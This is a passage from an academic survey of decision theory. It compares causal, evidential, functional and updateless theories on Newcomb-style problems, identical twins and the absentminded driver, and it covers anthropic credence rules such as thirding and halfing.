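An agent who sees the million can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, and so does EDT, because the choice is no longer evidence about contents the agent can already see. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so this policy is worth only $11,000 on average. MacDermott and colleagues point out that defenders of EDT who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich face the same question here. Before the forecast, followers of either theory would want to commit to leaving the $1,000.

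FDT recommends the policy in the top row. To do so, it changes CDT's formula in two ways. It evaluates policies instead of acts, and it does not condition on what the agent sees. The first change is not enough by itself. An agent that compares policies but takes it as given that the million is there calculates that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so it still takes both. Theories that make both changes are called "updateless".

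If the predictor has examined the agent's policy, an ordinary physical arrow runs from the policy to the prediction. "Updateless CDT", which maximises E[U | do(Π = π)] on a graph with physical arrows and no logical ones, therefore recommends the same policy as FDT.

The problem does not clearly favor updateless theories. An updateless agent that sees a million dollars turns down another $1,000 that it could take without losing anything. Neal reports that supporters of both EDT and CDT widely consider two-boxing rational in this case. The table shows which policy does best on average, but not whether the agent should still follow it after seeing the money.

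### Twins with the same source code

In the other problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. In Barnett's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The agent knows that the code will produce the same policy in both players, but can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

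Neither player observes anything before choosing, so it makes no difference whether a theory is updateless. The result depends on what an intervention on the policy means. MacDermott and colleagues describe two possibilities:

- **Physical.** The intervention changes the result of compiling the code in this machine only. The shared code is a common cause of the two policies, and no arrow runs between them. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the twin does.
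- **Logical.** The intervention changes what the code compiles to everywhere. An arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

Updateless CDT uses the physical graph and defects, while FDT uses the logical graph and cooperates. Crossing the two distinctions gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
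|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that uses observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The verdicts for Newcomb's problem depend on the predictor looking at the agent's own policy. If it instead ran another copy of the source code from an archive, that copy would be in the same position on the physical graph as the twin. Changing the policy in the agent's machine would not change the forecast, so updateless CDT would take both boxes.

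### What would follow from a different output

To use the logical graph, an agent has to know what else would be different if its algorithm gave a different output. FDT has no settled account of this.

Barnett argues that FDT could recommend any act. If a deterministic decision function in fact returns act a, an agent evaluating act b must suppose that the function returns b, which contradicts a mathematical fact. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that b leads to an enormous payoff.

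This argument relies on a definition that Barnett pieces together from the writings of Yudkowsky and Soares, on which a statement depends on the function's output if it follows logically from that output. A supporter of FDT could deny that classical consequence is the right relation. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since people generally manage to reason about logical claims they are unsure of. Barnett accepts that a theory can use a relation nobody has fully analysed, as CDT uses causation, but still asks what the agent should hold fixed. If the twins' code returned "defect" instead of "cooperate", an exact copy would presumably defect too. It is harder to say what a program with a few different lines would do.

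In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues described a related difficulty about evidence. Experimenters can estimate what CDT needs by assigning acts at random, and what updateless CDT needs by assigning policies at random, but they can't make a piece of code compile differently everywhere at once. Without a formal theory of logical causation, an FDT agent can't find out what it needs to know, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It conditions on the policy instead of intervening on it, so it needs only correlations. As the table shows, it agrees with FDT on all three problems, and it seems to differ only on cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

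One such case is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking is harmless. Barnett thinks this case is clear enough to count against conditioning on policies. Being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of the lesion, so updateless EDT recommends not smoking. Intervening on the policy doesn't change whether someone has the lesion, so a causal theory recommends smoking.

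### When a policy comes into existence

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based CDT, keeps the intervention on the policy but allows only physical things in the graph. Each value of the policy node has the form "be the kind of agent that takes act a in this problem" and makes the corresponding act certain. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has arrows to the choice and the forecast. The forecast determines the contents of the opaque box, which together with the choice determine how much money the agent gets. Barnett uses the same graph for ordinary CDT. The two theories differ only in the node they intervene on, and policy-based CDT recommends taking one box.

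Barnett argues that an agent can choose a policy, not merely have one, because a policy is just a set of pairings between problems and acts. An agent who can choose the act in each problem can therefore choose the policy.

Another of Barnett's examples shows that putting the policy upstream of a forecast does not turn CDT into EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. She receives the letter. EDT recommends paying, because given the letter she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. But her policy has no arrow to the termites and only affects the cases in which the letter arrives. If t is the probability that she has termites,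 a policy of paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000t, so CDT recommends refusing.

These calculations require specifying which physical thing the policy node stands for. Barnett takes it to be the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, which could be a computer file or pseudocode on a napkin, as long as it led to the running system. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. The initial state of a deterministic universe would also determine the policy, but it doesn't count because it doesn't implement a decision procedure.

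According to Barnett, the twin problem is therefore incomplete until we know where the twins came from. In one story, a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students who never make mistakes each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node, with arrows to both agents' acts, so policy-based CDT cooperates. In the other story, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build agents with the same algorithm. Each agent's policy now begins with its own designer and doesn't affect the other agent's policy, so policy-based CDT defects. The programs may be identical, line for line, in the two stories. FDT cooperates in both, because its recommendation depends only on the two agents computing the same function.

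Updateless CDT defected against a twin with the same source code because the graph placed the policy in the compiled program, after the code had split into two copies. If the policy node is the code itself, as Barnett proposes, updateless CDT cooperates, even though the physical facts are the same. So authors who agree that only physical causation matters and that the agent should choose a policy can still disagree about what to do.

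Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein about a blackmail case. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI agent and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has obtained the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it never pays. If p is the probability of blackmail, then under ordinary CDT modifying has an expected value of −150p and not modifying has an expected value of −100p, so the agent doesn't modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein think a policy-based causal agent would reason in the same way, since it can't affect the researcher's copy of the code. Barnett takes the policy node to be the original code, from which that copy was made, so on his view a policy of refusing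 to pay prevents the blackmail and the agent should modify itself.

The rule about the earliest implementation creates difficulties in other cases. In Sobel's version of Newcomb's problem, the psychologist may have relied on a gene or on facts about the agent's childhood, which influence the policy but do not implement it. If the forecast depends on them directly, an intervention on the policy leaves the forecast unchanged, and policy-based CDT should recommend taking both boxes. Barnett reaches the one-boxing answer by assuming that the forecast depends on the policy itself. With human agents, it may be unclear which description is correct. Barnett admits that the line between a lesion that influences someone's policy and a lesion that is part of it looks worryingly arbitrary.

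### Ignoring what one has observed

Barnett's agent chooses as though it were at the policy node, so its later observations don't change the probabilities it uses to compare policies. It still acts on those observations, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. The lack of updating therefore usually makes no practical difference. For example, someone who plans for both rain and sunshine will still carry an umbrella when it rains.

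It does make a difference when a predictor cares about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In an example originally from Vladimir Nesov, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks for $5. If it lands heads, he pays $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have handed over the $5 after tails. The coin lands tails. CDT and EDT both take this as given and refuse to pay. Policy-based CDT, with a perfectly reliable psychologist, gives

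- a policy of paying: ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,997.50;
- a policy of refusing: $0.

The agent therefore hands over $5 even though it knows that it will get nothing in return. Barnett accepts this result but doesn't think the case itself provides a compelling argument for it. But an agent following the theory would not pay a psychologist who kept tossing the coin until it landed tails, because no policy would then earn the agent the million.

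Barnett's defence rests on a different example, from Derek Parfit. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert promises a stranger a large reward for taking her home, but she can't lie convincingly. Once she is home, CDT and EDT both advise her not to pay. Because she foresees this, she cannot promise sincerely, so the stranger leaves her in the desert. Even once she is home, a policy-based agent compares being rescued and paying with being left behind, rather than treating her arrival as settled. She would therefore pay, and she can honestly say so.

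The hitchhiker example is more persuasive than the coin example because the hitchhiker gets something for her money. She is alive and at home, and would not be if she were the kind of person who refuses to pay. The agent who sees tails gets nothing for paying, since she could have benefited only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it didn't. Someone could accept Barnett's advice about the hitchhiker and still want a reason to extend it to the coin.

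### Ranking decision theories

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the agent's decision theory as a cause of the prediction and asks which theory would do best if everyone followed it. The model has a structural equation for each variable, which computes it from its parents and an error term that stands for all other influences on it. An "agent" is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets.

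For Newcomb's problem, the model includes a set of background facts that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. These can affect the agent's decision theory, the agent's beliefs, the choice and the forecast. The decision theory has arrows to the beliefs, the choice and the forecast, and the beliefs have an arrow to the choice. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 otherwise. If x is the small sum and z the large one, the payoff is

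U = xA + z(1 − Y).

Now imagine an intervention that makes everyone in the population follow the same theory, perhaps through education. Sjölander assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Under CDT, everyone takes both boxes. Let y₁ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, and y₂ the same probability when everyone follows EDT. The average payoffs are

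- CDT: x + z(1 − y₁);
- EDT: z(1 − y₂).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves x − z(y₁ − y₂). If Δ = y₁ − y₂ is the effect of the theory on the forecast, CDT does better when

Δ < x/z.

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. CDT followers each gain $1,000 from the transparent box, but they come out ahead on average only if following CDT makes fewer than one in a thousand of them lose the million. If the predictor is 99% reliable under either theory, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and EDT followers average $990,000 while CDT followers average $11,000. If the theory has no effect on the forecast, Δ is 0 and CDT followers average $1,000 more.

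We can't infer the value of Δ from the predictor's past record. A predictor might do well by looking only at age, sex and education, which adopting a new decision theory would not change. If everyone switched to EDT, its forecasts would stay the same and many would be wrong. A predictor that examined eye movements, body language or brain activity might detect the switch, and Δ could be large.

This result ranks decision theories rather than acts because the intervention is on the decision theory. It applies to a policymaker who can influence how people reason. In the same equations, intervening on A alone adds x to the payoff and leaves Y unchanged, whatever the size of Δ. A two-boxer can therefore agree that society would be richer if everyone learned EDT, and still take both boxes. To get advice about the act from Sjölander's result, one would have to argue that the agent at the boxes is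 choosing a decision theory, much as Barnett argues that the agent is choosing a policy.

The ranking also can't distinguish between theories that recommend the same act. Sjölander assumes that two theories lead to the same forecasts if they make everyone choose the same way. EDT and FDT then receive the same score in Newcomb's problem, although they recommend one-boxing for different reasons. Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, tells agents to maximise what they themselves would get instead of an average over the population. It scores best when a theory affects people's payoffs only through their acts. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes and does as well as CDT.

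Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, put a forecast of this kind into a computer simulation. Their agent follows infra-Bayesianism, an approach that allows some uncertainty to remain without probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α read that policy and forecast one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The expected reward is

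10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below it. This is Sjölander's threshold again, since changing p from 0 to 1 changes the forecast's probability by 2α − 1, and x/z is 1/10. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the forecast depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment did not test whether an agent could discover for itself that a predictor was reading its policy.

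## The absentminded driver and the scope of a single choice

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy can affect both the choice and the forecast. The absentminded driver's policy also has two effects, because he may apply it at both exits. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the problem involves no outside predictor, and that only the driver's poor memory links the two acts.

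A causal graph of the drive has one act variable for each exit, D₁ and D₂, with an arrow from each to the payoff U. If the driver leaves at the first exit, D₂ represents what he would have done at the second and makes no difference to U. Under CDT, he should choose the act a that maximises E[U | do(A = a)], but this graph has no variable A. When he reaches an exit, he knows his present act is D₁ or D₂, but not which.

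The two readings lead to opposite choices. Suppose the driver has been following the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3. If his present act is D₁, leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, so he should continue. If it is D₂, he has already passed the first exit. Leaving is then worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so he should leave.

The driver could weight the two answers by how likely he thinks he is to be at each exit. But CDT's advice also depends on whether choosing at one exit settles what he does at the other. Economists debated this question in 1997 without mentioning causal or evidential decision theory.

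### Choosing for the rest of the drive

In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the driver reconsiders his whole policy when he reaches an intersection, and whatever he picks applies there and at any later exit. Let α be his credence that he is at the first exit, and p the probability of continuing that he is considering. If he is at the first exit, the whole drive is still ahead, so p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, only one act remains, and p is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The value of p is therefore

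α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The slope of this expression is 7α − 3 − 6αp, so the best p is

p = (7α − 3)/(6α).

The best p is 2/3 only if α = 1, so the driver would keep to his plan only if he were certain that he had not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein consider that belief unreasonable. They set α at 3/5, because someone following the plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. The best p is then 1/3. With this α, switching p from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the driver's expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, but the same switch lowers the expected payoff calculated at the bar from 4/3 to 1.

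The new policy isn't stable either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit only a third of the time, so his credence α in being at the first should be 3/4, and the best p is then 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives 5/12, then 11/24, and so on. If q is the probability he currently expects to use, then α = 1/(1 + q) and the best p is (4 − 3q)/6, which equals q only when q = 4/9.

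At 4/9, he sees no reason to change. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a policy time consistent and show that it is the only one in this problem. But it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, from the bar, compared with 4/3 for the best plan, so the best plan is not time consistent.

The calculation holds the driver's location fixed while he considers different policies. This is correct for CDT, since nothing he does now can change which exit he is at. The calculation also assumes that his new policy will govern a later exit, which requires an arrow from his present choice to his later act. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that if he knows he may revise his policy again, he is naive to expect to stick to the new one.

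### Choosing for one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry reject that arrow. They hold that a driver at one intersection can "determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection", and that any other kind of control would be wizardry. They add that the same reasoning applies at both intersections, and that the driver knows this.

So let q be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other exit, and p the probability with which he continues here. If he is at the first exit, p is worth 4p(1 − q) + pq. If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3p, as before. Weighting these by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q) gives

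[4q + p(4 − 6q)]/(1 + q).

This is a straight line in p, so unless it is flat, the driver should either continue for certain or leave for certain. Continuing is better than leaving by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

| Expected probability of continuing (q) | Value of leaving here | Value of continuing here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4/9 | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

He should continue at this exit if he expects to leave at the other, and leave if he expects to continue there. At q = 2/3 the two acts are equally good, so a driver who expects to follow the best plan gains nothing by departing from it. The plan is ratifiable, in the sense used for Death in Damascus. The 4/9 policy is not, because a driver who expected to follow it would do better by continuing for certain at the exit in front of him.

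The driver uses the similarity between the two exits to form a belief about q, but not to compare his options. CDT treats the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies in the same way.

Aumann and colleagues' calculation has the same limitation as the resting point in Death in Damascus. At q = 2/3, every value of p is worth 1.6, so the calculation gives the driver no reason to continue with probability 2/3 instead of leaving. It shows only that he would want to change any other policy if he knew he was following it. Arbital adds that followers of logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, find it strange that he needs a second, more complicated argument to reach an answer he already had in the bar.

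The calculation also requires a way to randomise. Without a coin, q must be 0 or 1, and in both cases the driver has a reason to do the opposite. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to the debate in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, say that the paradox is strongest in this case, which Aumann, Hart and Perry had suggested was not very interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, and that this set need not include tossing a coin.

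The plan is worth 1.6 at an exit but only 4/3 in the bar because the driver judges its value twice on a drive that reaches both exits, and only once on a drive that ends in the disastrous area, which is worth 0. An average over visits to exits therefore gives more weight to the better drives. Grove and Halpern, in the same debate, noted that the driver would accept an offer of 4/3 to call off the trip before leaving, but would refuse it at an exit he was certain to reach.

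A companion piece by Aumann, Hart and Perry, *The Forgetful Passenger*, shows the same effect for someone who has no control over the car. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each intersection, where the passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, a ticket has an expected return of $25, so it is a bad purchase. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection makes $5 on average, because tickets bought at the second intersection are worth $50. So he makes no mistake if he buys a ticket at an intersection after refusing one at the start. This differs from the driver's paradox, which is about whether the driver should depart from what he planned to do at an exit once he is there.

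### Whether a new choice would carry over

Piccione and Rubinstein had described the one-exit approach in their original paper, under the name "modified multiselves", after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They proved that the best plan always passes its test. But they thought both approaches had some intuitive appeal and neither was valid in every case.

Aumann, Hart and Perry called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied by asking what mysterious psychic process would lead the driver to believe that a change in his present act is a one-off and no evidence about what he will do later, even though he will face identical circumstances.

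This reply is weaker against CDT than against a theory that counts evidence. A CDT agent can accept that leaving here is strong evidence that he would leave at the other exit. If the evidence comes from a shared policy that influences both acts, intervening on one act removes the arrow from the policy to that act and does not change the other act. To support the 4/9 answer, the present choice would have to cause the later act.

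Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case where it does. A computer program works out the driver's policy at each intersection and then asks him to type Y or N. Typing Y carries out the policy. Typing N erases the program and installs another, which from then on continues with a fixed probability p* at every intersection without asking him.

Suppose the program's answer is the best plan, p* is 1/3, and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. By the first formula above, Y is worth 1.6 and N is worth 1.8, so he should type N. This requires no wizardry, since the new program physically controls any later exit. But a driver who types N whenever asked will type it at the first intersection and average 1 instead of 4/3.

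His reason for typing N also disappears once he expects to type it. The new program never prompts him, so if he is the sort of driver who types N, he can be prompted only at the first exit, where N is worth 1 and Y is worth at least 4/3. This puts him in much the same position as the man in Damascus.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, a program that continues with probability 4/9 is the only one that never gives the driver a reason to type N, whatever p* is. They don't count this in favour of 4/9, since it would be easy to invent another test that this policy fails. But the example shows that the dispute is partly about physical facts. The driver's new decision can affect a later exit if it leaves a lasting trace, such as a changed program or a new habit, but not if he forgets the decision along with the intersection.

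Battigalli (1997) lets a decision maker who reconsiders change the present act and behaviour in situations that the original plan would never have led to. His reasoning is that one cannot send new orders to agents who are already acting on the old ones. The driver faces no situations that the plan rules out, so he controls only his choice at the present exit, and the best plan is still optimal when he reconsiders. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption suitable for some teams but not all, since an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire.

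Halpern proposed that replanning happens only the first time the driver reaches an intersection. That sets α at 1, and the original formula then gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that a driver who wants to change his plan might infer that he is at the first exit, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But they object that a driver who finds no reason to change his plan can't infer this, and may well be at the second exit.

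### Two selves

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that in a properly formulated decision problem, no path takes an agent through two situations he cannot tell apart. He avoids the question by replacing the driver with two agents who have the same interests. Each is equally likely to be the one at the first exit, neither knows which exit is his, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

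If one agent continues and the other exits, the result is 4 when the one who continues comes first and 0 when he comes second, for an average of 2. The shared payoffs are therefore:

| | Other agent continues | Other agent exits |
|---|---|---|
| This agent continues | 1 | 2 |
| This agent exits | 2 | 0 |

If the other agent continues with probability q, continuing is worth 2 − q and exiting is worth 2q. The difference is 2 − 3q, which is zero at q = 2/3. So in the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3, which is also the driver's best plan.

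Lipman (1997) observes in *More Absentmindedness* that this is essentially Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument, and the algebra confirms this. An agent reaches an exit with probability (1 + q)/2. Multiplying this by the advantage of continuing from that exit, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), gives 2 − 3q. Gilboa measures the advantage per drive, while Aumann and colleagues measure it per visit to an exit, but both measures change sign at the same value of q.

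The two-agent version also has equilibria that the driver cannot use, because he can't tell the two agents apart and so can't give them different instructions. For example, if one agent always exits and the other always continues, neither can do better by changing, and their average payoff is 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry exclude such equilibria by requiring the same reasoning at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection is more basic: they doubt that anyone would see the drive as involving two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's choice as given. They also note that this description rules out control over a later exit by definition. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) supports Gilboa on one point, since it finds that a classical model without repeated information sets can represent the driver's story.

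Laboratory experiments suggest that the extra equilibria matter for real pairs. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, describe Huck and Müller's earlier test of Gilboa's version. Players with randomly chosen partners behaved roughly as the symmetric equilibrium predicts, while players who kept the same partner learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other staying on the road. Deck and Sarangi warn that a second person also introduces other motives, such as concern for the partner's payoff.

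In one experiment, researchers tried to make individual subjects absentminded. Students at the University of Arkansas used handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. Every five seconds they had to choose "stay" or "exit" on a road map while also matching letters for money. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, some time apart, and the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second. Later, without time pressure, the students programmed a car with one instruction for both exits. A substantial number behaved as the paradox describes. This is evidence that people are tempted to exit once they are on the road. It doesn't settle whether they should, and it concerns only the version in which the driver can't toss a coin to decide, because the students could program only "stay" or "exit".

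### An average of interventions

Aumann, Hart and Perry's rule is simple to express on the graph with D₁ and D₂. The driver works out the effect of his act separately for each place he might be, and averages the results:

value of a = α E[U | do(D₁ = a)] + (1 − α) E[U | do(D₂ = a), D₁ = continue].

The second term needs the condition because the driver can be at the second exit only if he continued at the first. The expression has the same form as Lewis's and Skyrms's averages over causal hypotheses, but its hypotheses also include the agent's location.

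It also corresponds to an experiment. Suppose 900 drivers follow the best plan. All of them reach the first exit and about 600 reach the second, making 1,500 visits. An experimenter picks one visit at random and dictates what the driver does there, but doesn't intervene at any other exit. If the order is to exit, the average payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If the order is to continue, it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The experimenter could instead issue an order that stays in force for the rest of the drive, or give the driver an order in the bar. Each kind of order corresponds to a different meaning of do(A = a).

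| What the intervention sets | Value of continuing with probability p, if the driver expects q | Policy that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The present exit | [4q + p(4 − 6q)]/(1 + q) | 2/3 |
| The present exit and any later one | [4p − 3p² + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) | 4/9 |
| Both exits, from the start | 4p − 3p² | 2/3 |

The average also works for more complicated problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general formula for the weights under thirding. An agent's credence that it is at a particular decision point is the probability of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of visits to all the points that look the same. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which develops algorithms for such problems, also combines CDT with a compatible rule for forming beliefs.

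But the choice of scope remains an assumption. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), it is controversial how a player should reason about what a choice implies for earlier and later choices at indistinguishable points. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states that the equilibria CDT and EDT lead to can differ only with absentmindedness. Someone who forgets an earlier observation but never faces the same situation twice does not have to settle the question of scope.

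### One policy node for both exits

Including the driver's policy as a variable in the graph avoids the question of which act is the driver's own. An influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variables an agent chooses and which are payoffs. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) draws the driver's problem with one decision node for the policy and arrows from it to a separate chance node for each exit. The policy is then the only thing the driver chooses, so it is clear what an intervention on the choice would be.

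In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) keep the two exits as decisions and make the policy the common mechanism for both, in the sense of the mechanised graphs used for Newcomb's problem. Each arrow from the policy to an exit represents an independent draw from the same distribution.

They use this graph to distinguish forgetfulness from absentmindedness. In one of their examples, a forgetful Bob submits a move in a game, and on the day of the game has to confirm it without remembering what it was. In another, an absentminded Bob sees a coin showing heads and cannot remember whether he has already decided to turn it over. An ordinary graph represents both cases the same way, as two decisions for Bob with no arrow between them. When policies are added, forgetful Bob has a separate policy for each decision, while absentminded Bob has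 one policy with arrows to both. Two decisions can share a policy only if they offer the same options and the agent has the same kind of information at each.

To represent a single coin toss in the bar, Fox and colleagues add a variable for its result, with arrows to both exits. In games with several players, absentmindedness can mean that no equilibrium exists if players randomise afresh at each decision. Letting them randomise once at the start guarantees an equilibrium, but the driver then loses the advantage of separate draws.

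Fox and colleagues also mention agents that learn a "memoryless" policy, which depends only on the current state of their environment. Such an agent applies the same rule at every time step, so it counts as absentminded. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) gives an example close to Isbell's organisation. A committee that must fix in advance one rule for accepting offers behaves like an absentminded bargainer, even if every member knows exactly how much time is left.

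Setting the policy node to p gives an expected value of 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, and the driver needs no credence about his location. Fox and colleagues justify the shared node by citing Aumann, Hart and Perry's view that the driver controls only his current act. But intervening on that node changes his act at both exits, as in the calculation he would make at the bar before setting out. This gives the same answer as Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis but differs from it on what the driver controls.

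If he is already at the second exit, setting the node also changes an act he has already performed. A strict causal decision theorist will object to this, as they would to updateless theories in general. The objection is weaker here than in the problem with two transparent boxes, because the driver learns nothing about the road or the payoffs when he reaches an intersection, so he has no such information to disregard.

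### Location as a variable

A third kind of graph has a variable A for what the driver does now and a variable L for the exit he is at, with arrows from both to the payoff. In this graph, do(A = a) is well defined. No arrow runs from A to L, since leaving or continuing cannot change where he already is.

The graph still needs his act at the other exit, which is harder to place. If he is at the first exit, the other act comes later, and happens only if he continues now. If he is at the second, the other act came earlier and helped bring him here. So the direction of influence between the two acts depends on the value of L, but an arrow in a causal graph has a fixed direction. One solution is to draw a separate graph for each location and average over them, which brings back the average of interventions.

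L is also unusual because its value can change during a single drive. Whether Cheryl has a potassium deficiency is a fact about a particular day, so one record per day is enough. On a drive that passes both exits, L is 1 and later 2, so recording it requires a table with one row per visit instead of one row per drive.

The probability of each location depends on the policy, so the graph must also have an arrow from the policy to L. This does no harm when the driver intervenes on A, because the policy keeps its old value. But suppose he intervenes on the policy. That changes both how he acts and where he is likely to be, and the value of p becomes

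[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p).

The numerator counts a drive's payoff once for each exit the driver reaches, and the denominator is the expected number of visits, so the expression gives the drive's payoff averaged over visits. This average is highest at p ≈ 0.53, where it is about 1.67, compared with 1.6 under the best plan. Choosing this p raises the average partly by reducing the expected number of visits, but it yields only about 1.28 per drive, less than the best plan's 4/3.

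A driver who intervenes on his policy should therefore count each drive once and leave L out. If he intervenes only on his present act, he needs L, and the policy he expects to follow fixes its probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein mention the more drastic option of not maximising expected utility at an intersection when the probability of being there depends on what one does there. That would remove the conflict with the plan, but it would also leave the driver with no causal calculation to make at the exit.

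## Credence about where one is

So far, CDT's calculations have used 1/(1 + q) as the driver's credence that he is at the first exit, where q is the probability with which he expects to continue. This is the credence under thirding, but halfing gives a different one, which changes CDT's advice.

### Counting visits or counting drives

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define thirding in terms of expected visits. If an agent cannot tell several locations apart, its credence in being at location L is

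P(L) = expected visits to L / expected visits to all of these locations.

Under halfing, each history that the agent could be in keeps its prior probability, and the agent divides this equally among its possible locations within that history. If history h has prior probability P(h) and contains n such locations, each location gets credence P(h)/n.

For the 900 drivers who follow the best plan, thirding counts all 1,500 visits equally. Since 900 are to the first exit, a driver's credence in being there is 3/5. Halfing counts the 900 drives equally and splits each of the 600 that reach the second exit evenly between the two exits. The first exit gets 300 from the drives that end there and 300 from the others, so the credence is 600/900, or 2/3.

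| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/(1 + q) | q/(1 + q) |
| Halfing | 1 − q/2 | q/2 |

Halfing and thirding agree if the driver always leaves (q = 0) or always continues (q = 1), because he then knows in advance how his drive will go. For every q in between, halfing gives the first exit more credence.

### Arguments for each rule

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) sets out Adam Elga's argument for thirding in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin that evening. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, so heads has probability 1/3.

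The obvious drawback of thirding is that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing she did not foresee. Applied more widely, thirding also favours hypotheses on which there are more places one might be. In Nick Bostrom's example, a "presumptuous philosopher" is almost certain of the cosmological theory with the most observers before anyone has tested it experimentally.

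David Lewis defended halfing by arguing that Beauty gets no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But he accepted that if she then learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double-halfers" reject this increase and keep 1/2 on Monday as well. The halfing rule that Briggs examines also gives 1/2 on Monday.

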